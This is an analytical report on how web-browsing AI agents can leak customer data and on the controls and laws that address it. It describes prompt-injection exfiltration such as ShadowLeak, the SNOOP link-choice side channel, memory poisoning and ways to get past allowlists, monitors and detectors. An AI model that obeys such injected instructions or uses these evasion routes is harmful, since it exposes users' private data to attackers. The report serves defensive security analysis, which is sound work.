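Defences that rely on the model to ignore the instructions did much worse than those that block requests. The allowlist result is credible because the attacker's domain was not on the list. The other filters' zero results are weaker evidence. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks any path containing "collect", the word used in the paper's sample attack, but a real attacker would choose another. With the entropy filter on, the agent never tried to send anything, so the filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided high-entropy strings because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how it could have known about a filter on its outgoing requests. They also didn't test any of the filters on split data.

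Tests on a small local model do not measure how vulnerable current commercial agents are. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found otherwise for one standard attack. When they planted instructions to send out a secret, agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash leaked it in only 0.38% of attempts. An attacker who keeps refining the instructions, as Radware's researchers did, might succeed considerably more often.

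### Five million requests a day

Having few leaks is good for the customer but makes each one harder to detect. A second example is an organisation with 5,000 users who each start 20 agent runs a day, with 50 page loads per run. Its agents make 5,000 × 20 × 50 = 5 million requests a day. Suppose one of these requests is a leak and the detector always catches it.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Chance that an alert is the leak | Work at 10 minutes per alert |
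|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 0.002% | 8,333 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.02% | 833 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 0.2% | 83 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 2% | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 17% | 50 minutes |

Even at one false alarm per 100,000 requests, the organisation would need an analyst working full time on these alerts. On a day with one leak, 50 out of 51 alerts would be false.

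*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same argument to a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms.

Published detectors are often far from the rates in the lower half of the table. The detectors that Chauhan and Revankar compared on single prompts raised false alarms on 1.5% to 18% of harmless prompts. If the best of them did as well on web addresses as on prompts, it would produce 75,000 false alarms a day here. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a customer of ChatGPT or Claude doesn't have. Chauhan and Revankar's test set had 1,000 harmless prompts, too few to establish a rate of one in 100,000 for any detector.

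Security teams already receive more alerts than they can read. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The centre's monitoring tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. Nearly half were "benign triggers", in which the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. An alert about an agent that reads a contract and then opens a new supplier's website would also be a benign trigger. The network monitoring could not detect four of the period's 11 successful attacks. The centre runs an unusually open network, so a typical company's numbers may be lower.

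A company can reduce false alarms by judging larger units than single requests. The organisation in the example has 100,000 runs a day, so a detector that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 would raise 10 false alarms a day. Judging whole domains can work better. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) reports 18 false-positive domains in six days of traffic that peaked at 47 million lookups an hour. But that detector looks for domains that receive many unusual lookups. The paper's example of a slow leak is ten credit card numbers over six hours, whereas ShadowLeak sent one request. A company might therefore detect bulk theft with a manageable number of alerts but miss the loss of a single record.

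AI models can also sort alerts, but they discard some real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a system in which Gemini makes the final assessment, within limits on which alerts it may close. The system kept 61% of attacks in one set of test environments, with 5.8 false positives a day, and 57% in a new set. A model that reads web addresses can also be attacked through them, because the attacker may have written those addresses. The paper cites LogInject, an attack that plants instructions in log fields for the model that later analyses them.

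### Why the log comes too late to stop a leak

A single page request can leak a record within seconds. The log entry may take minutes to reach the customer, or up to half an hour in OpenAI's case, and an analyst then has to notice it. Streaming the logs live shortens the wait, but the alert still arrives after the request has been sent, too late to stop the leak.

Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023), in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*, criticise most earlier DNS detectors for letting a lot of data out before raising an alarm. Their detector runs inside the DNS resolver. It keeps a running estimate of how much information each domain has received and blocks further lookups once the total passes a threshold. It detected leaks as slow as 0.7 bytes per second, but at that speed a 40-byte record would leak in under a minute. In server-side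 browsing, the equivalent place for such a detector is the provider's network, where the customer cannot install anything.

The exported log is much more useful to an investigator, who already knows roughly where to look. In the earlier example of the leaked home address, the company had the hostile email and knew when the HR manager's research task ran. With the full URLs, it could search that one run for the domain named in the email. If the email had disappeared, an analyst could read the 50 or so URLs by hand. Even a poor detector that wrongly flags one request in 100 would raise half a false alarm on average in a run of that size.

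An investigation that starts soon enough can also limit the damage. The company can replace a leaked password, warn the payroll office about a leaked address, or delete the instructions that ZombieAgent left in ChatGPT's memory before they cause another leak. But it needs to keep the logs long enough. Yang and colleagues found that investigations at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average, while OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for only 30 days.

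### When no address contains sensitive data

All these methods rely on the agent putting the stolen data into its requests in some form. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues described an attack called SNOOP, in which the attacker instead learns about the user from which links the agent chooses to open.

The attacker adds a link for further reading to a page the agent is likely to visit. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers a choice of topics. In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The site offers "Clinical Outcomes" and "Biological Mechanisms", and the agent opens the second because it fits the task. On the next page, it chooses "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". The attacker now knows what the agent is researching, although the agent has only requested addresses such as /ref/B and /ref/B1.

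An agent's choice among k links reveals at most log₂ k bits, or 2 bits for four links. SNOOP therefore starts with links on broad subjects and uses the link the agent picks to choose the next set. It needed about six or seven rounds per question. An AI model then reconstructs the user's question from the links the agent followed.

Liang and colleagues tested four agents, each with three commercial models. SNOOP recovered the concepts in users' questions with an average F1 score of 0.89, and facts about the users with 0.80. When the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones, the score for concepts fell to about 0.10, so the information came from the choices.

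The conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers used a saved copy of part of the web and planted their link on 2,600 pages that agents had opened early in trial runs. The scores also exclude cases in which the agent left no usable path, 6% in one set of questions and 17% in the other. SNOOP recovers subjects and personal facts, not exact secrets such as a password or a social security number. But the subject alone can be confidential for a company, for example if an employee is researching a takeover target.

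A complete address log would contain all of these requests, but a DLP pattern would have nothing to match, because the addresses are short and few, and opening them is a reasonable way to do the task. An investigator who already suspected the site would still need to know which topic each link stood for, and SNOOP generates its pages as the agent visits. A log that also kept each page's text would help.

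Liang and colleagues tried four existing defences, including one that tracks where sensitive data flows, and none lowered the F1 scores by more than 0.03. Their own defence fetches every link on a page and lets the agent choose among local copies, so the attacker cannot tell which link the agent chose. This cut both scores to 0.39, but it also more than quadrupled page fetches. The 5 million daily requests in the earlier example would become more than 21 million, and false alarms would increase in proportion.

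## Controls that block the request or route it back through the customer

To stop a leak, a control has to act after the model has chosen a web address and before the provider's server requests it. Several products now do this. The simplest cut the agent off from the live web without showing the customer what it tried to do. Others either let the customer approve or refuse each request or send it through a network the customer controls.

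### Keeping private data and the web apart

ShadowLeak needed one agent that could both read a mailbox and open web pages. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this kind of setup, in which an AI system has private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Separation removes the ability to send data out from any session that can read private data.

Companies can set this up in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for building and running agents, where the developer chooses network rules for each session's sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, under "limited" networking with no hosts listed, web search and web fetch return nothing, but the agent can still read files attached to the session. A second agent could have web access and no files. For employees who use Claude directly, the equivalent control is much less precise,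 since the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off web search for the whole organisation.

Separate agents can still handle some mixed tasks if the web research comes first. To compare a supplier's terms with last year's contract, an employee can have one agent collect the published terms, then give them to a second agent that has the contract. Hidden instructions in the terms could still distort the comparison, but the second agent would have no way to send the contract out. This doesn't work when the web request depends on private data, such as a tracking number in an email. The employee would have to copy the number to the web agent, though they would at least know what they were sharing.

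Shared storage can undo the separation between the two agents. Managed Agents sessions can use a memory store, which Anthropic keeps after the session ends. If both agents use the same store, a hijacked agent could save part of the contract there, and the agent with web access could later read and leak it.

### Cached browsing

With cached browsing, the agent reads a copy of a web page that the provider stored earlier. The agent may still try to open an attacker's address with stolen data attached, but the attacker's server receives no request.

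OpenAI offers this as Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls it "deterministic", meaning the restriction holds whatever the model does. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and in June began extending it to personal accounts and ChatGPT Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

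OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page updated in early December 2026, lists the mode's current restrictions. Browsing uses only cached content, and deep research and agent mode are off. ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis. Users cannot approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace. The page does not mention the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, but the limit on live browsing should cover it.

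Employees lose many useful functions in this mode. Deep research is unavailable, and search results may be missing or out of date, so the mode is a poor fit for checking today's prices. OpenAI recommends it only for people and organisations that handle sensitive data.

Cached browsing should also stop ZombieAgent, because opening stored copies of pages sends nothing to the attacker, however many the agent opens. For the same reason, the attacker can no longer tell which links the agent chose, so cached browsing should stop SNOOP too.

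Lockdown Mode does not stop leaks through connected apps, and OpenAI's larger customers get less protection from them by default. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators control the apps, and Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn them off. A hijacked agent could then put an employee's details in a shared document that the attacker can read. OpenAI advises administrators to allow write actions only if they are sure an attacker can't see the result. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, because the app can supply data for a leak but is less likely to send that data to an attacker.

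Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. On self-serve Business accounts, an employee can turn it off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, it is part of a role, and only an owner can restore full access, by removing the employee from that role.

Turning the mode on does not change what the compliance log contains. If an agent tries to open an attacker's page and fails, the customer gets no additional record of the attempt.

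### Allowlists for browsing and code

An allowlist keeps browsing live but limits it to named sites. In Claude Managed Agents, a single list covers code in the sandbox and the web tools that run on Anthropic's servers. Fetching a page from any other host returns an error, and web search leaves out results from those hosts. Lan and colleagues tested an allowlist in 30 runs, and it stopped every leak.

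Cowork's allowlist does not apply to web search or web fetch, so Claude can still use them to read pages on domains the administrator has not approved. Changes to the list do not affect sessions that have already started.

Allowlists suit agents with narrow jobs, such as checking three suppliers' price lists every morning. They are impractical for open-ended research because nobody can list in advance every site the agent might need.

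Attackers may also be able to receive data on an allowed site. Anthropic's list specifies hosts, not individual pages, so allowing a file-sharing service allows every account on it. If a storage provider gives each customer a subdomain, a wildcard for that provider also allows an attacker's subdomain. The Azure address in AgentFlayer and the Bing address in SearchLeak both belonged to services that many companies would allow.

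Another setting lets the sandbox reach GitHub, GitLab and the main public software registries so that agents can install packages. Some of these sites also accept uploads, so stolen data could be sent there. The setting does not add any sites for web fetch.

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026), an outside review of the beta version in April, found that the sandbox could reach several hosts the researchers had not listed. Anthropic seemed to need these hosts to run the service, but they did not appear in the configuration customers could retrieve. The restrictions otherwise held. The researchers could not get around the proxy, and lookups of unlisted domains failed, which should close the kind of DNS channel Check Point found in ChatGPT's sandbox. However, networking was unrestricted by default and the built-in tools ran without approval, so customers had to turn on the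 protections themselves.

### Limits on app actions and approval prompts

An allowlist is little help with connectors, because the connected service is already an approved destination. The customer needs to limit what the agent can do through that service.

OpenAI lets administrators restrict the parameters that app actions accept across a workspace, and people who build workspace agents can add restrictions for a particular agent. An administrator might, for example, let agents send email only to addresses at the company's own domain. This would stop an agent from emailing a contract to an outsider, but not from opening a web page with the contract's text in the URL, because that is not an app action.

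Approval prompts leave the decision to a person. OpenAI's workspace agents need approval by default before they change anything in a connected app, but the agent's author can adjust this. In Cowork, employees must approve a connector's write actions for each task unless an owner permits standing approvals. Employees can also use Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode unless an owner turns it off.

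Requiring approval for write actions would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the agent only read email and opened a web page. Requiring approval for every page might have, but an employee would then have to make 50 decisions for a research task with 50 page loads. The employee would also have to notice that one address ended in a suspicious string, and people who have just approved 30 harmless pages are unlikely to read the next address closely. If a workspace agent runs on a schedule, there may be nobody available to approve the pages it opens.

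### Asking the customer's security service first

Inline inspection lets the customer's security software decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. Microsoft offers it for Copilot Studio, its tool for companies that build their own agents. Before an agent uses a tool, it sends the details to a security service and waits for an answer. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or software that the customer wrote. Defender also checks actions that retrieve knowledge for the agent, according to Microsoft (2026).

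The request contains the user's recent messages, the results of recent tool calls, the model's reason for choosing the tool and the exact inputs it plans to use. In an example from Microsoft, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent has the right address but also plans to send a blind copy to an attacker. The security service replies that the agent should not send the email because of the blind copy. When a service blocks a tool call, the agent stops and tells the user.

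A customer with this control can examine the full web address before the request leaves and compare it with what the agent has just read. If the address contained "SmFuZSBEb2U=", the service could decode it and find "Jane Doe" in the latest tool results. The comparison would still produce false alarms, because a harmless web search for a supplier would match a contract that names it. If the service stores these requests, the customer also has a record of the agent's planned actions that doesn't depend on the provider's log exports.

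The service has one second to answer. If it takes longer, the agent behaves as if the service had approved the call, according to a June 2026 copy of Microsoft's developer guide. Microsoft's setup instructions are less clear. They say an administrator can choose whether the agent continues or stops when the service fails to respond, with continuing as the default, but a note on the same page says the agent continues after one second and doesn't mention the choice. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a manual for one of the security products that can answer these requests, says the administrator's choice applies to timeouts. A customer can check whether it does by connecting a test service that takes two seconds to answer.

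The organisation in the earlier example made 5 million page requests a day, so its security service would receive an average of 58 queries a second, or 174 if all the work fell within eight hours. If one query in 1,000 timed out, 5,000 requests a day would go ahead without inspection. Blocking them instead could interrupt as many as 5,000 tasks. False alarms would also be more disruptive than they are in a log. A service that wrongly blocked one request in 10,000 could stop 500 tasks a day while employees waited for the results.

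The choice of security product matters too. Microsoft sends the product the results of earlier tool calls, but CrowdStrike's collector doesn't scan them, so it may miss a match between an address and a private email. Copilot Studio accepts only a decision to allow or block the whole call. If a customer sets a CrowdStrike rule to remove sensitive text, it reports the problem and lets the call through unchanged.

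Inspection covers custom agents that use Copilot Studio's "generative orchestration", in which a model chooses the tools, but not older "classic" agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak and SearchLeak, is a separate product. The customer must also share chats and tool results with the security service, which may process them in another country.

### Sending agent traffic through a controlled network

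A customer can also regain something like its own gateway log. Microsoft warns that traffic from Copilot Studio agents' custom connectors goes directly to the internet by default, and that the organisation cannot see which destinations they reach. Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* describes how to send agent traffic through a Microsoft proxy first. The customer can then block sites by address or category, block known malicious sites, and control file transfers. The proxy logs requests that break these rules, and its traffic logs identify the agent.

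Microsoft runs the proxy, so the feature is more like a rented gateway than a way to route traffic back through the customer. In June 2026 it was still in preview. It did not cover Bing searches, worked with a limited set of connectors, and could not pass traffic to another company's DLP tools. All agents in an organisation had to share one set of rules. These network controls also require a Microsoft Entra Internet Access licence.

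Anthropic offers something closer to customer-run egress. In May 2026, its *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced self-hosted sandboxes, which let companies run agents' tools on their own infrastructure. *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that the model stays at Anthropic, while a program called a worker runs on the customer's machines. The worker collects a task, carries out Claude's tool calls, and returns the results. If Claude runs a command to download a web page, the request leaves through the customer's network, where a gateway can record or block it.

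Web search and web fetch still run on Anthropic's servers, and the self-hosted environment does not limit them. A company could move the sandbox into its own data centre, lock down the firewall, and still lose data through web fetch without any record on its network. To prevent this, the developer has to turn off both tools and give the agent a browser that runs on the customer's side. The developer could instead restrict the tools to certain domains, but the requests would still come from Anthropic's servers. Cloudflare offers a template for running Claude agents on its infrastructure, with browser tools, allowlists and custom proxies.

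Self-hosting also makes the customer responsible for securing the sandbox, restricting its network access and keeping its logs, according to Anthropic's *Security model*. If the customer doesn't restrict outgoing traffic, a hijacked tool can contact any host. Tool results still go to Anthropic because the model needs them to continue. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, a customer can also run the whole service on its own infrastructure. Both options were still in beta at the end of 2026.

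OpenAI added local execution to its Agents SDK, a developer toolkit, in April 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a hosted sandbox that by default can reach only public internet locations. A company considering the sandbox would need to ask Google whether the sandbox's traffic can be sent through the company's own proxy.

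These products are for companies that build agents. For employees, Anthropic has a version of Claude Desktop that gets its model through another provider, such as Google or Microsoft. This version applies the sandbox's allowlist to web fetch. Its optional search tool runs in the desktop app, so queries pass through the customer's firewall and proxy. But the model provider may also offer its own server-side search. None of this changes where ChatGPT's deep research sends its requests from.

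### Browsing from the employee's machine

A company that already has a good gateway may find it easier to move browsing back to the laptop. With Cowork's built-in browser or Chrome extension, the gateway can inspect the agent's requests as it does the employee's own. Microsoft also has a setting for agents that run from a laptop's command line, such as GitHub Copilot CLI. According to *How to manage the Internet Access profile* (2026), a company can use it to send these agents' traffic through Microsoft's gateway and keep another vendor's gateway for everything else.

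Local browsing gives the company a record of the leak, but the laptop has to stay on and online until the agent finishes. The more serious drawback is that a hijacked agent in the employee's own Chrome profile may be able to use every site where the employee is signed in. In a cloud browser with separate sign-ins, it can use only the accounts the employee has opened there.

Administrators can reduce this risk by limiting Claude in Chrome to a list of trusted sites, as Anthropic suggests for companies testing the extension. Anthropic also blocks high-risk sites and automatically checks each browser action. These checks can use a screenshot of the page, and Anthropic may keep a copy. A company that moves browsing to the laptop for privacy could therefore still send Anthropic images of internal pages. Cowork's web fetch could still bypass the company's gateway.

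### Signed requests

ChatGPT's cloud browser already signs its requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard for such signatures, known as Web Bot Auth. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and signs each request with the matching private key. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature.

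The customer plays no part in this exchange. The signature identifies the provider, not the employee or company that gave the agent its task. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, state that a valid signature does not show that an agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. In ShadowLeak, the attacker's server would have received a properly signed request containing stolen data.

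A signature could help if an honest website found another company's data in its logs, because the site would know which provider to contact. But it may not prove exactly what the agent sent, because the proposal only requires a signature to cover the site's name, not the rest of the web address. Someone who copied such a signature could attach it to a different address on the same site until it expired. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a signed OpenAI request whose signature was valid for one hour.

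### The ShadowLeak request against each control

The comparison assumes that an agent has read the HR message, encoded the employee's name and home address, and is about to open the attacker's web page with the result attached. It also assumes no other protection, such as the limits OpenAI introduced after ShadowLeak. The table is based on how each control works, not on tests.

| Control | Does the data reach the attacker? | What the customer learns |
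|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | No, because the agent that reads mail has no web access | Nothing new |
| Cached browsing | No, because the attacker's server receives no request | Nothing new |
| Allowlist that covers web fetch | No, unless the attacker can use an allowed site | The failed attempt, if the provider logs it |
| Limits on app parameters | Yes, because opening a page is not an app action | Nothing new |
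| Approval for write actions | Yes, because the agent only reads | Nothing new |
| Approval for new sites | Only if the employee approves | Whatever the employee notices and reports |
| Inline inspection | Yes, unless the service recognises the leak within a second | The full address, if the service stores it |
| Microsoft's proxy for agents | Yes, unless a rule blocks the site | The destination, if the proxy handles that type of request |
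| Self-hosted sandbox with web fetch on | Yes | Nothing on its own network |
| Self-hosted sandbox with a customer-run browser | Yes, unless the customer's network blocks it | The full address, if the gateway decrypts traffic |
| Browser on the employee's laptop | Yes, unless the gateway or DLP tool blocks it | The full address, if the gateway decrypts traffic |
| Signed requests | Yes | Nothing |

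Small changes to the attack would affect some of these results. If the attacker rented space on a storage service the company allowed, the allowlist would no longer stop the leak, and a gateway would be less likely to block it. If the agent sent one character per request, as in ZombieAgent, the security service would have to approve or block each address before the next one arrived. It could detect the leak only by comparing each request with earlier ones, and by then some of the data would have leaked.

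Separate sessions and cached browsing would still work against both changes, because neither depends on recognising a suspicious address. A company that uses these controls might never learn of an attack unless it found the malicious email in its own mail system.

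## What law and contracts require of providers

Keeping records of what agents do, giving those records to the customer, and telling the customer about a breach or a fixed flaw are separate duties for a provider. The main EU and US rules impose parts of each, mostly for personal data or particular industries. Neither these rules nor the standard data-processing terms of OpenAI or Anthropic expressly entitle an ordinary business customer to a list of the pages its agent opened.

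### Records under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When an employee asks ChatGPT to research the day's email, the employer is normally the controller and OpenAI the processor. OpenAI and Anthropic accept the role of processor in their business terms.

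Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It doesn't specify which events to log. Article 30 requires processors to keep records of the kinds of processing they do for each customer, but a provider could comply without recording any web requests.

A better argument for request logs comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) treat the ability to detect a breach in good time as an essential part of Article 32 security, and mention log analysis as one way to do it. A provider that kept no record of its agents' web requests would struggle to show that it could detect a leak. But a provider could meet this duty by analysing its logs without sharing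 them.

Article 28 requires a contract between the controller and the processor. Under it, the processor must help the controller with security and breach notification, taking into account "the information available to the processor", which would be little if the provider had deleted its request records after a day. The processor must also allow audits and supply whatever the controller needs to check compliance. A customer could argue that this covers the record of one suspicious task, but the provider could reply that an audit report is enough.

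### When the 72 hours begin

Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller "without undue delay", with no limit in hours. According to the EDPB, the processor shouldn't wait to assess the risk, and if one incident affects several customers it must report to each of them.

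The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In principle, a controller becomes aware when its processor informs it. If a provider has promised to notify customers within 48 hours and discovers a leak at noon on Sunday, it must notify them by noon on Tuesday. A customer notified then has 72 hours, until noon on Friday, to report the leak. No deadline starts before the discovery, so if the provider never looks for leaks, the customer may never learn of one it would have to report.

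The hypothetical company whose payroll office received the suspicious call has good reason to suspect a leak, but probably lacks reasonable certainty. The EDPB allows a controller a short investigation before treating it as aware of a breach, but expects the investigation to start promptly.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a company loses a USB key containing unencrypted personal data. It must report the loss even if it can't tell whether anyone read the key, because it no longer has the data. When an email leaks through an agent, the original stays in the mailbox, so the company has no missing data to indicate a breach. It has to ask the provider and, if the provider is slow to answer, decide whether to notify the regulator on suspicion alone.

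The report to the regulator must include, where possible, the approximate number of people and records affected. The company could base these numbers on its estimate of the most data that could have leaked. Failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator can penalise inadequate security separately.

The EU may relax these rules. On 21 October, the member states announced a negotiating position on data protection and cyber reporting (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches companies have to report, but it has not yet changed any obligation (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). The EU institutions will negotiate next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Giving customers more time to report would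 not make providers look for leaks any sooner.

### Whether obeying a hidden instruction is a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the unauthorised disclosure of personal data. In an attack like ShadowLeak, a stranger receives an employee's name and home address, which is clearly an unauthorised disclosure. A breach of security is less obvious, because nobody breaks into the provider's servers, and the agent uses a mailbox the employee connected and a browser that works as designed.

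The EDPB's guidelines help the customer here, because they count as personal data breaches not only attacks from outside but also incidents in a company's own processing that violate security principles. A processor must also handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) defines these as the contract plus any instructions given through the tools in its services. An employee's prompt fits that definition, but an attacker's email does not, even if the agent obeys it.

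A provider could object that the customer chose to connect the mailbox and leave web access on. OpenAI's addendum makes customers responsible for certain configuration and design decisions, but its examples are retention periods and deletion, and it leaves OpenAI's own security obligations in place. A provider could also argue that Article 32 requires appropriate, not perfect, security. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in December 2023 that a disclosure by outsiders does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate.

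That argument is about fault, but the duty to report a breach does not depend on fault. The more convincing reading is that a leak like ShadowLeak is a personal data breach, which the provider must report once it knows that data has leaked. The guidelines date from 2023 and do not discuss agents that follow injected instructions, so a provider could still contest this reading.

The contract's wording could affect whether a provider has to notify the customer. OpenAI promises notice of "a breach of security" affecting personal data that it or its suppliers process. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) covers "a breach of Anthropic's security", which leaves more room to argue that the attack exploited the customer's mailbox instead. A contract cannot remove the GDPR's duty to notify, but a customer the GDPR does not cover may have to rely on the contract.

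Both promises are also limited to personal data. If an agent leaked source code, a price list or the terms of a takeover, with no information about any person, neither the GDPR nor these notice clauses would require the provider to tell the customer. The customer would have to look for a duty to notify elsewhere in its agreement, such as in the confidentiality terms.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise in their contracts

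| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 24 February 2025 |
| Deadline for breach notice | Without undue delay after OpenAI becomes aware | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours of Anthropic becoming aware |
| Details of the breach | Not specified | Where reasonably possible, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the response |
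| Help after a breach | Reasonable help with the customer's legal obligations | Reasonable cooperation with the customer's investigation |
| Audits | At most one a year, at the customer's expense; OpenAI may provide a summary of audit reports instead where the law permits | Normally at most one in 12 months, at the customer's expense; sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it |
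| Access to logs | No right in the addendum | No right in the audit or breach clauses |

Anthropic's promise to cooperate with an investigation is the most useful of these terms for a customer that wants the record of a particular task, but it applies only once there is a security breach. A company that only suspects a breach cannot use the clause to get the record it needs to prove one.

Audit rights are a poor substitute for access to request records, because an audit normally checks whether a provider has suitable controls and follows them. The parties must also agree on confidentiality before an audit and, at Anthropic, on its scope and timing. By the time the auditor arrives, the provider may have deleted the records.

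Anthropic lists automated and manual log analysis among its methods for managing vulnerabilities, which commits it to keeping some logs, but it does not specify what they contain or how long it keeps them. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* requires suppliers to create and retain audit records for all systems and networks they use to deliver their services. OpenAI may follow the same practice itself, but its customer addendum promises only "reasonable and appropriate" security measures.

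The compliance logs that both companies offer are therefore features of particular plans, not rights under these addenda. Anthropic's 48-hour promise also doesn't cover every company that uses Claude. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, the addendum applies automatically to its own commercial customers, while companies that use Claude through another company's platform are subject to that platform's terms.

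Microsoft's or Google's terms could apply. In their standard data-protection terms as of 2025, both companies promised to notify customers of a security incident promptly and without undue delay, but set no limit in hours. Google's definition of an incident, like Anthropic's, referred to a breach of the provider's own security.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has more explicit logging rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places a matching duty on the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

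Both duties apply only to logs the company controls. If an agent browses from the provider's servers, the provider controls the original record, and the customer must keep only what it has received or downloaded. Neither article requires the provider to hand over the rest. A provider could keep six months of logs internally while letting customers download only the last 30 days.

Article 13 helps the customer a little more. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs. This supports a request for access, but it doesn't require the logs to include the address of every web page the agent visits.

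Most office assistants fall outside these rules. The high-risk category covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Summarising email and comparing suppliers' terms are not on the list. An employer that used a general assistant to rank job applicants could turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and could then become its legal provider under Article 25. The employer would take on the provider's duty to keep logs, but it still wouldn't control the logs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers.

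Even for high-risk systems, the rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

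A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The same regulation lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and to retain data it needs to check compliance. A customer has no equivalent power and could only ask the AI Office to act. The office would then be investigating compliance with the AI Act, which does not require this logging for an ordinary office assistant.

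### Financial and health rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to record all incidents that affect their information systems. More detailed rules from 2024 also require them to log network traffic activity. A bank can log traffic on its own network, but for requests that leave from an AI provider's servers, it depends on its contract with the provider.

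DORA sets minimum terms for that contract. The provider must help the bank with incidents involving its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the provider. OpenAI's limit of one audit a year would be hard to reconcile with those rights, so the bank would probably need additional terms. An assistant that summarises email may not support such a function, in which case DORA entitles the bank to help with incidents but not to unrestricted audits.

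In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep for three years the business communications they send and receive. The rule covers an email that an agent sends to a client on the broker's behalf. A request for a web page is much harder to fit under the rule, even if the address contains a client's details. A broker could therefore archive all its correspondence as required and still have no record of a leak like ShadowLeak.

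US health law comes closer to requiring the provider itself to keep a log. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals and the vendors that handle patient data for them must have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. This requirement would apply to an AI provider that processes patient records for a hospital. It does not specifically require logging web addresses, and it gives the hospital no general right to the vendor's logs.

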